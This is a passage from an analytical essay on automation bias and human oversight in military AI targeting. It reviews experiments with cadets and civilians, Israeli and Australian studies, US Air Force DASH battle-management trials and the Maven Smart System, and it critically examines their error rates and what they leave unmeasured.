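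Another result fits the training explanation better. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser was well tested as when told that it was still undergoing testing. The description made little difference to the young civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call the cadets' response better calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but both kinds of adviser in the experiment were right half of the time, so the description was no guide to accuracy. The same habit would help officers if the test results supplied with their software were honest, but hurt them if the results were inflated.

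Testing cadets before and after the relevant courses would separate the effect of teaching from the effect of who attends West Point. A stronger design would assign cadets to the courses at random.

### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people much less information. Participants played a drone operator visiting 12 sites. At each site they saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They could study it for as long as they liked, but it contained no clue to the answer.

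Participants then rated their confidence and heard a robot's opinion. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. It actually processed nothing, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The experimenters had also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe option.

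In the first experiment, 135 university students worked with a life-size humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. They changed their answers in 58.3 percent of the trials where the robot disagreed and in about 1 percent of those where it agreed. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference. The students' first answers were 72.1 percent accurate, but in trials where the robot disagreed, their final answers were only 53.8 percent accurate. Accuracy across all trials fell less, to roughly 63 percent, because the robot agreed in half of them and the students then almost always kept their first answers.

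The students did not give in blindly. Had they changed 58.3 percent of their answers without regard to which were right, they would have kept 41.7 percent of their correct answers and corrected 58.3 percent of their wrong ones:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463

If the students had been equally likely to give up right and wrong answers when the robot disagreed, their accuracy in those trials would have been about 46 percent. It was almost 54. The published figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones, assuming their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the others. The students evidently had some sense of when they were unsure. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence in their first answer was 66 when they kept it and 49 when they changed it.

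Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 US adults, whose first answers were 65.0 percent accurate. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 41.3 percent. It would have been about 45 percent if they had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers, so these figures suggest they were slightly more likely to give up a right answer. Yet the paper's statistical model indicates that, as in the first experiment, participants were less likely to change a correct first answer. The two results are hard to reconcile unless first answers were much more accurate than average in the trials where the robot disagreed. The second experiment clearly shows a large loss of accuracy, but it is poor evidence on how selective people were about which answers they changed.

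Participants also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, by about 16 points in both experiments, even though its agreement was random. Those who had wrongly identified civilians as enemies were as likely as anyone else to have the robot agree with them. Measures of automation bias that count changed answers do not detect this effect, because the answer stays the same. In a real unit, a more confident analyst might stop looking for contrary evidence or pass the target on with fewer reservations.

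Participants changed their minds about firing almost as readily as about identification. When the robot disagreed, their decision on whether to fire the missile contradicted their own first identification in 62 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. But they were less willing to abandon the answer "civilian" than "enemy". This supports the suspicion that people demand more from a machine that recommends killing than from one that recommends restraint. If soldiers behave similarly, bad advice would cause more missed enemies than civilians mistaken for enemies, given equal numbers of wrong recommendations in each direction.

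Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and recommend repeating the work with military personnel. The task required participants to remember which symbol appeared on a photograph, which is not a skill analysts use. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to a second opinion when they are uncertain and cannot check.

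It is also debatable whether deferring to the robot was unreasonable. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given their mistaken belief that the robot was better, it made sense to change answers they doubted. Their only evidence for this belief was the robot's claim that it could process the images, but they had no evidence against it. They still relied on the robot more than its true accuracy justified, so their reliance counts as automation bias.

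### Why the results differ

The experiments are easier to compare on one measure, the share of correct first answers that people gave up after wrong advice. The figures below are estimates of that share from the published results, and the one for online adults is the least certain.

| Group | Correct answers given up | What people could check | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | about 10% | Visible features and a guide | Written message |
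| Young civilians, same task | about 35% | Visible features and a guide | Written message |
| Students with the robot | about 53% | Only their memory | Talking humanoid |
| Online adults with the robot | about 70% | Only their memory | Humanoid or machine |

The adviser's appearance explains little of the gap between the robot experiments and the aircraft task. In the online experiment, participants advised by a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box changed 65 percent of their identifications when it disagreed, compared with 68 percent for the humanoid and 69 percent for a machine that talked. A difference of three or four points is far too small to account for the gap. Even the text-box machine had introduced itself aloud at the start, though, so the experiment did not test a completely impersonal adviser.

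Being able to check the advice probably matters more. In the easier aircraft rounds, a respondent who doubted the algorithm could compare the wings and tail with the guide. In the robot experiments, the evidence had disappeared before the robot spoke. This fits Lyell and Coiera's earlier finding that automation bias depends on how much mental work it takes to check the advice. But the young civilians gave up correct answers more than three times as often as the cadets, even though both groups saw the same aircraft and had the same guide. Being able to check seems to help mainly people who are good enough at the task to do it.

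Differences in feedback may have widened the gap. People in the aircraft experiments learned their own practice scores before any adviser appeared, so cadets who had scored well had reason to keep their answers when the adviser disagreed. The drone participants were right about two thirds of the time or more but were never told this, and they underrated themselves relative to a robot whose advice was random. An analyst who never learns whether past identifications were correct is in a similar position.

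Some targeting work resembles the aircraft task, such as comparing a vehicle on clear video with reference images. An analyst who sees only a score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, and not the messages and movements behind it, is in a position more like that of the drone participants. The same analyst could face both situations in one shift, so a single figure for automation bias would not describe either of them.

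Both the aircraft and robot experiments used advisers that were right only half of the time, so the best a team could do was match the person alone. The experiments measured the damage from bad advice, but not whether a better adviser would have made up for it. How often the students in the first robot experiment gave up right and wrong answers allows a rough estimate. It assumes that they would have responded in the same way to a more accurate robot, which is plausible because they never learned how accurate it was. On that assumption, the robot would have started to help once it was right about 66 percent of the time. With a robot that was right 90 percent of the time, the students' accuracy would have risen from 72 percent alone to about 86 percent, still below the 90 percent that the robot would have achieved without them.

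## Experiments on decisions to fire or to approve a strike

Identifying a target and deciding whether to attack it are separate decisions, and people may accept a machine's answer more readily for one than for the other. In a few recent experiments, military personnel decided whether to use force, with or without a machine's help. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system, and Australian officer cadets made about as many correct decisions with wrong AI labels as with correct ones. Both results count against the idea that soldiers automatically obey machines, but they are much weaker evidence of how many errors a human–machine team would make. The Israeli study measured willingness to approve strikes, not errors, and the Australian study tested few people, with labels that were wrong half the time.

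### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. Participants considered simulated strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, decision-makers might defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who answers for its mistakes.

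Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the collateral damage would be high. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers call the preference for human sources strong evidence of algorithm aversion, and Shereshevsky writes that they found no evidence of automation bias. The result resembles one from the nine-country aircraft survey, in which people changed their answers most often in response to a well-tested human analyst.

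The gap could be larger at high collateral damage even if participants distrusted the AI no more in those cases. Suppose an officer thinks that intelligence from analysts is right 90 percent of the time and intelligence from the AI 80 percent. If the officer wants to be 70 percent sure before approving a strike that endangers no bystanders, either source is good enough. If the officer wants to be 85 percent sure before approving a strike that would kill several bystanders, only the analysts are good enough. The same distrust of the AI therefore changes only the second decision.

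It is also unclear why the gap disappeared. According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier (2026), both experiments in *AI for Military Support* compared AI with human analysts, and participants in the second also saw three items of source data for each strike. If only the second experiment included this detail, some other difference between the two could have contributed. Participants might have closed the gap by approving more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the analysts', which would have opposite consequences for the people near the targets. The abstract describes the detail as promoting "more thoughtful evaluations", but these improve targeting only if they lead to more correct decisions. In some of the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explanations increased misplaced trust.

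The same reader's summary links higher approval to being male, being politically conservative and feeling vengeful towards the adversary. None of these characteristics affects whether a target is valid, so two officers looking at the same intelligence may decide differently for reasons that better software would not remove.

### Approval rates and error rates

A lower approval rate does not necessarily mean fewer wrong strikes. Suppose officers receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 correctly identify fighters and 20 wrongly identify civilians. They approve 90 if they believe analysts produced the recommendations and 75 if they believe an AI did. The effect on errors depends on which 15 additional recommendations they refuse.

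| Source and pattern of refusals | Approved | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 90 | 18 | 8 |
| AI, with all the extra refusals falling on civilians | 75 | 3 | 8 |
| AI, with refusals falling equally often on both groups | 75 | 15 | 20 |
| AI, with all the extra refusals falling on fighters | 75 | 18 | 23 |

The approval gap is 15 points in all three AI cases. If the officers can tell which recommendations are wrong, their caution prevents most of the false positives without adding any misses. If they refuse regardless of which are wrong, they prevent three false positives and add 12 misses. At worst, they protect no civilians and let 15 more fighters go. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to include both valid and invalid targets and report how often participants approved each.

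A preference for human sources also does not rule out automation bias. If 20 of an AI's 100 recommendations are wrong and officers approve 95 of the 100, they must approve at least 15 wrong ones. They are relying on the AI too much even if they would have approved 98 recommendations from an analyst. Officers could therefore show both algorithm aversion, by trusting the AI less than a person, and automation bias, by trusting it more than it deserves. Shereshevsky's conclusion does hold if it is narrowed to the claim that participants did not defer to the machine more than they deferred to people. That result is relevant to legal scholars who worry that commanders will defer more to a computer than to a person because it seems objective.

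Refusals to approve strikes with high expected collateral damage are particularly hard to interpret. An officer may accept that the target is a fighter but still refuse because the strike would be disproportionate, and such a refusal does not correct a targeting error.

The number of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day, or about 18,000 a year. Officers who approved the AI's targets only half as often as the analysts' would still approve about 90 times as many strikes. An army could therefore be averse to algorithms and still kill many more people by using them. Shereshevsky considers this increase a more profound risk than deference to machines, even if every target is lawful, because armies have never had to attack everything that the law allows and have often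 lacked the capacity to do so. This argument is theoretical and does not come from the experiments.

### Australian cadets at a remote gun

An Australian team scored decisions about whether to shoot as right or wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes their experiments in 2024 on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. Trainees were told that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked if they wanted to shoot.

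In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin, approached one of the gunner's colleagues and took out either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past a colleague and took out either a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a rifle or gun and wrong if they had a camera or phone. A third of all the clips had correct labels on the screen, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and names objects in video.

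The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear video | Degraded video |
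|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The text of the paper gives these as the results for the rifle-and-camera series alone, but they must cover both series, because they average to the overall rates and cadets were right in only 61 percent of the rifle-and-camera clips in clear video. The blurring may not have caused the whole drop between the two rounds, because the second group included more second-year students and fewer of its members had taken the academy's course on military ethics.

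The camera caused most of the errors. The researchers chose it for its unusual shape, because soldiers and AI systems encounter unfamiliar objects in real operations. They used a statistical model to estimate how often cadets decided correctly when the person wore military clothes and the labels were wrong. In clear video, cadets were right 94 percent of the time if the person had a rifle and 32 percent if the person had the camera. In degraded video, they were right 87 and 20 percent of the time. So about two thirds of cadets would shoot the person with the camera in clear video, and four fifths would in degraded video. By similar estimates, 14 percent would shoot a person with a phone in clear video and 26 percent in degraded video.

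Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They write that in clear video, cadets were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have withheld fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have shot. This contradicts the camera results, in which most cadets shot someone they should have spared. The percentages make sense if they instead mean that 96.1 percent of the cadets' decisions to withhold fire were correct and 68.9 percent of their decisions to shoot were.

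On that reading, cadets in the clear round shot about 41 percent of the people with a camera or phone and failed to shoot about 3 percent of those with a rifle or gun. In the degraded round, the corresponding figures were about 52 and 8 percent. False positives greatly outnumbered misses, so the cadets were too ready to shoot. A force that accepted the paper's interpretation might train its gunners to fire more readily, which would increase false positives.

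### Whether a real effect could have escaped notice

The differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was small and could have missed a real effect. In the clear round, with about 216 decisions for each type of labelling, cadets did 2.7 percentage points better with correct labels than with incorrect ones. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 points worse to 11 points better. In the degraded round, with 108 decisions for each type, they did 2.8 points worse with correct labels, with an interval from about 15 points worse to 9 points better. These intervals are calculated as if every decision were independent, although each cadet made 12.

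Combining the rounds narrows the interval to between about 6 points worse and 8 points better. That excludes an effect as large as the one in the robot experiments, where wrong advice led participants to give up more than half of their correct answers, and makes one as large as the effect on West Point cadets unlikely. If the Australian cadets had abandoned a tenth of their correct decisions because of wrong labels and corrected a tenth of their errors because of right ones, the difference would have been 10 points. But the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five points, which would amount to 50 errors over a thousand decisions.

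The average could also hide a larger effect on the clips with the camera, because the researchers' model gave a single estimate of the labels' effect for each series and did not separate the camera from the rifle. Correct labels could help most on the camera clips, which most cadets got wrong without help. But only about 54 decisions in the clear round and 27 in the degraded round combined the camera with a correct label, so an effect that saved one camera-holder in ten would probably not have been statistically significant.

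In the other series, the weapons and phones were so easy to recognise that cadets were right about 94 percent of the time in clear video and 90 percent in degraded video. Correct labels could therefore prevent few errors. Wrong labels could still have caused errors, but a cadet who can plainly see a phone has little reason to believe a "gun" label.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that some cadets may have disregarded these labels because they had been told the labels could be wrong. The researchers also suggest that people trust their own senses more than an unfamiliar machine, even when they think the machine is probably accurate. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake.

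Dobos and colleagues think the result suggests that under-reliance on AI may be a persistent problem. But the labels in this experiment were right only half of the time, so ignoring them was roughly the right response. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future work use labels that are right 80 percent of the time. That would better test whether cadets accept useful advice and whether they stop checking a system that usually works.

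The cadets also had plenty of time and nothing else to do while they watched the clips. Some thought 20 seconds was too long and felt no urgency. In earlier monitoring experiments, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once. A gunner who had to watch several screens, or fire within two seconds, might use the labels much more.

Cadets' own accounts offer some support for the idea that people depend more on advice when they cannot see well. In clear video, about 54 percent of their answers about incorrect labels reported some effect on the decision, positive or negative. In degraded video, about 67 percent did. However, people are often wrong about what influenced them, and the recorded decisions show no clear effect.

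The cadets' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They usually felt they had made the right decision even when they had not, and they were more confident with degraded video than with clear video. This matters because Peng and colleagues' theorem allows an arrangement in which a reviewer overrides the machine only when certain. Under that arrangement, cadets who confidently mistook the camera for a weapon would have overridden a correct label and fired.

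A 2023 pilot study by the same team had suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions. The team recommended a more tightly controlled follow-up experiment, and the 2024 results did not confirm the influence. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical concern about vision AI is unwarranted or at least premature, and that some of the optimism may be unfounded too. Their conclusion is reasonable for a gunner with a clear view, plenty of time and an unreliable labelling system, but the experiments provide little evidence about the harder scenes for which an army would want the software.

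### Which systems US officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied the attitudes of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He surveyed them in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of hypothetical products and estimates how much each feature changes people's answers. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies, covering how forces use them, what outcomes they produce and who oversees them.

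Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when a person kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko concludes that these findings contradict earlier claims that service members uncritically defer to machines.

The survey responses show that officers distinguish between systems when they read descriptions of them, but the survey did not test whether officers defer to a particular recommendation when it arrives. An officer might favour close human control in a survey and then approve a recommendation without checking it, much as the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study acted against the procedure they had endorsed on a questionnaire.

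Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. He acknowledges that this trust may be mistaken and amount to over-reliance. The survey concerned strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate in a crisis. Lushenko thinks officers probably apply similar considerations to tactical decisions, but he did not test this.

### Unhurried participants and rapid approvals in Gaza

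Reports from Gaza describe much less scrutiny than these experiments suggest. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, summarises claims that human checks of machine-recommended targets lasted under a minute. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes a passage of *Black Box Warfare* that mentions approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of the unnamed sources behind the reporting on Lavender, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists.

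If the accounts are accurate, they do not necessarily contradict the Israeli experiments. The experiments found a preference between two sources of intelligence, while the reports describe how little the operators checked. Operators might approve AI recommendations in seconds and approve an analyst's even faster. They might also dislike the system but use it because their commander expects a certain number of targets. RUSI considers automation bias, pressure to produce and approve targets, and fatigue all likely reasons for the short checks. Participants in the experiments did not have to meet a commander's demand for targets or work through the end of a long shift.

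Time pressure could also change how scepticism affects a decision. A sceptical officer with enough time can ask for more video or look up a phone's history, but one with 20 seconds can only approve or refuse. If refusing requires a written justification and approving takes one click, many sceptical officers will probably approve. If the rules reward caution, the same officers may refuse valid targets. The preference that *Black Box Warfare* measured could therefore lead to more false positives in one unit and more misses in another.

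The reader who quoted the 20-second approvals wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were observing them. Observation may well make people more careful, but by itself it should affect decisions about both sources, so it does not easily explain why participants preferred human analysts. It could if participants wanted to seem careful about AI in particular, for example because they knew of the controversy over Lavender. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their cadets, who may have distrusted the labels because of news from Gaza and Ukraine or well-known chatbot errors.

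Another difference is that an officer approving real strikes may not know which source to distrust. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how analysts or systems had derived the information. An analyst may also add a summary to an AI's output and sign it, so that it looks like human intelligence to the approver. Algorithm aversion can make approvers more cautious only if they know an algorithm was involved.

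The experiments are more useful for judging one explanation of the Gaza reports, that soldiers generally tend to obey machines more than people. If they did, the participants in *Black Box Warfare* should have approved more strikes when the AI recommended them, but they approved fewer. This makes workload, targets set by commanders and the design of the approval process more plausible causes of rapid approval, though trust that operators build up over weeks of using a system could also contribute. An experiment could separate some of these causes by randomly giving personnel either 20 seconds or unlimited time to judge targets whose true identity the researchers knew, and telling only some of them that an AI had made the recommendation.

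## Military trials and records comparing people with machines

Armed forces also have their own personnel test software in simulated battles, and they keep records of mistakes in real ones. This evidence comes closer to war than the laboratory experiments do, but the forces choose which results to publish. The US Air Force has reported that machines plan attacks much faster than people and, in one trial, with far fewer errors. It has published much less about the errors people and machines make when they work together.

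### The first two DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas. In each, several companies and an in-house team built prototype software for battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces in combat.

DASH 1, in April, was about deciding which actions towards an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, are possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. Teams made decisions about seven times faster with the software, which responded to more than twice as many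 problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to the release. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said that "machine answer errors were on par with human error".

Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, because everyone used the software in the second scenario, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The statement about errors is harder to interpret, because Cannon did not say whether he meant their number or their rate. If the error rate stayed the same, software that gave three times as many valid answers as people would also give three times as many wrong ones, for example 240 valid and 60 wrong compared with 80 valid and 20 wrong.

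Cannon also gave no error figure for the crews that used the software. According to the release, assessors measured how much the software improved both accuracy and speed, so the Air Force probably has such a figure.

In DASH 2, in July, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target already identified, so an error meant choosing an unsuitable weapon, not mistaking a civilian for a fighter. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Its accuracy was again "on par" with people's. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

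Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, each set of 300 would include 90 bad ones. A crew with three minutes per problem would have 0.6 seconds to check each solution, so it would rely on the software to rank them. The accuracy of the few top-ranked solutions would then matter much more than the accuracy of all 6,000.

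Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the experiments, gave a more cautious account than the press release. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he recalled that the algorithm generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the crew generated three in 16 minutes. But the algorithm's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He thought that developers had too little time in two weeks to build in checks, and that people would have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

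The headline calls these errors hallucinations, which usually means that a model has invented something. In General Claude's example, the weapon is real but the software has ignored the weather. This kind of error is harder to catch, because a battle manager would probably notice a missile that does not exist, but would notice an unsuitable one only if they also considered the weather.

General Claude's remarks are consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because the crews also made mistakes. This weakens his case for human review, since crews that err as often as the software will not necessarily catch its errors. They could catch many if they make different mistakes, for example because they routinely check the forecast. The final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the software, which should have shown whether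 crews caught its errors, but the release gives an accuracy result only for the software.

### DASH 3 and the gap in valid plans

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, US, Canadian and British personnel had the harder task of planning whole courses of action, such as an airstrike with its supporting forces or the protection of a disabled navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

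Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One enlisted participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers gave participants about 20 pages of briefing documents and an hour to solve the problems, and deliberately put them under stress. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read.

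The 48 percent figure therefore probably understates how well experienced planners do on familiar tasks. It is still relevant because staff in a war would also face new problems with little time. A more serious flaw is that the comparison sets the best of several tools against people in general. The Air Force did not publish figures for the other tools, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

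The best tool also depended on work by its developers, who had standardised the briefing data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to keep doing this as the data changed, and a mistake could spoil every plan the software made.

The 48 percent is the share of the crews' options that were valid. Crews would then choose among their options, so they would not necessarily have carried out a bad plan half of the time. If a crew generates three options and each has an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is about 86 percent. How often the crew would choose a valid one depends on how well it can judge its own plans, which the published figures do not measure.

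Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. But the experiment was a weak test of the problem General Claude had described, because the simulation could not fully include the weather. Staff introduced the weather's effects by hand, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed.

The published results also leave out the errors of crews using the software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and said this increased Nguyen's trust in the system. A crew that starts from the best tool's plans can correct at most three in a hundred, so it will do worse than the tool if it spoils more than three good plans in a hundred. The Air Force's figures support the claim that the best machine outperformed people on this task, but not the claim that a team would outperform that machine.

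### Later experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from different companies. The first identified and categorised objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. One battle manager said a task that used to take the crew 50 minutes to an hour was now so quick that they could do five or six. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends showed faster decisions and more options.

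Combining tools creates errors that testing each tool separately cannot reveal. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right in about 73 percent of cases. If the first tool labels a bus as a missile launcher, the other two may still choose a suitable weapon and produce a workable plan to destroy the bus. Assessors counting "viable" plans would not record this as an error unless they also checked the identification.

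The Air Force held another DASH event in the summer of 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) mentions data on the crews' workload but no error rates.

Ohlund expects software to take over more of the early work. He told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that a future "human-on-the-loop" would make final decisions after a computer had made, sorted and prioritised all the recommendations. By the usual definition that person would still be in the loop, because nothing would happen without their approval. But they would see only what the software had selected, which Talbert calls the triage trap. DASH's measures of speed and quantity would not show whether the software had discarded a good option.

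### Maven Smart System in exercises

The best-known American targeting software is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Its map combines intelligence from many sources, including objects that AI has detected in drone and satellite images. Staff can select a detected object, compare available weapons and order a strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. US forces have since used it in the war with Iran.

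The Air Force tested human-machine teaming in December 2024 to find out whether it improved the speed, scale and accuracy of attacks on targets that appear during an operation. Captain Edwardo Ramirez, who led the exercise, said that he expected the data to show that automation helped, and that the next step was for the AI to work more accurately (Henley, *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain*). The article does not report how accurate the AI was.

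Another exercise, in June 2025, had a better design. A Maven application recommended courses of action while the targeting staff worked out their own without relying on it, according to *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025). The lead planner, Captain Abby Brown, said the scenario focused less on quantity and more on the accuracy of recommendations. Because the application and the staff judged the same situations independently, the Air Force could calculate how often each was wrong and how often both were wrong on the same situation.

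Henley gives no such figures. The article says that the differences between the machine's recommendations and the operators' decisions highlighted human strengths such as intuition and experience. That conclusion would need evidence that the operators were right when they disagreed with the machine, since their intuition could equally have misled them.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find, identify and prioritise targets, assign them to units and sometimes fire live rounds at practice targets. The most widely repeated result about Maven is a staffing comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq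 war.

This is strong evidence that the software saves labour, but not that 20 people made as few mistakes as 2,000. Probasco calls the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project while commanding the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, targets do not hide among civilians and attacking the wrong one kills nobody.

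The new arrangement may reduce errors. Probasco says the manual process is full of opportunities for error, and CSIS quotes a Pentagon official who recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Software that passes coordinates on automatically could prevent the kind of copying error that sends a bomb to a neighbouring house. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If Maven does most of the gathering, analysts could examine each target for longer.

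But commanders can use the time they save to process more targets. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, and less for each step if several people handled it. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, the corps used Maven during the war in Ukraine to help pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, up to 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

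That officer may have been right to accept every time, if the algorithm was accurate and the cases were easy. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it supports this with the staffing result, not error rates. Cutting staff a hundredfold probably also removes some people who would have noticed a mistake.

### How accurate Maven has been

In 2017 Project Maven gave its early algorithms to US special operators in Somalia, who soon disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it flagged everything. The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to help the operators adjust the software. They began to find it useful at times, but Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were still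 wrong.

Even so, during a live raid the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. A detector that is usually wrong can still help a team if its users can quickly dismiss false detections. Users of the early version could not do this easily, and they stopped looking at any of its detections.

The share of detections that were wrong, more than half, cannot be compared with an analyst's error rate because it depends partly on how many real people and vehicles are in view.

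The display could also cause errors. Manson described a choice between outlining a detected person and covering them with a coloured blob, which might hide whether they had a weapon on their shoulder. An analyst could then misjudge whether the person was armed, even though the software had detected them correctly.

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and the project reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Human supervision here reduced later errors by improving the machine, a benefit that experiments on single decisions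 do not measure. This benefit depends on users checking closely enough to notice the decline.

These problems are now mostly of historical interest, since developers have had years to collect more data and train better models. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its current software can tell objects from non-objects with "high accuracy". That phrase does not show whether the software now outperforms analysts on the same images, or whether it helps them make better decisions.

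### What people get wrong without AI

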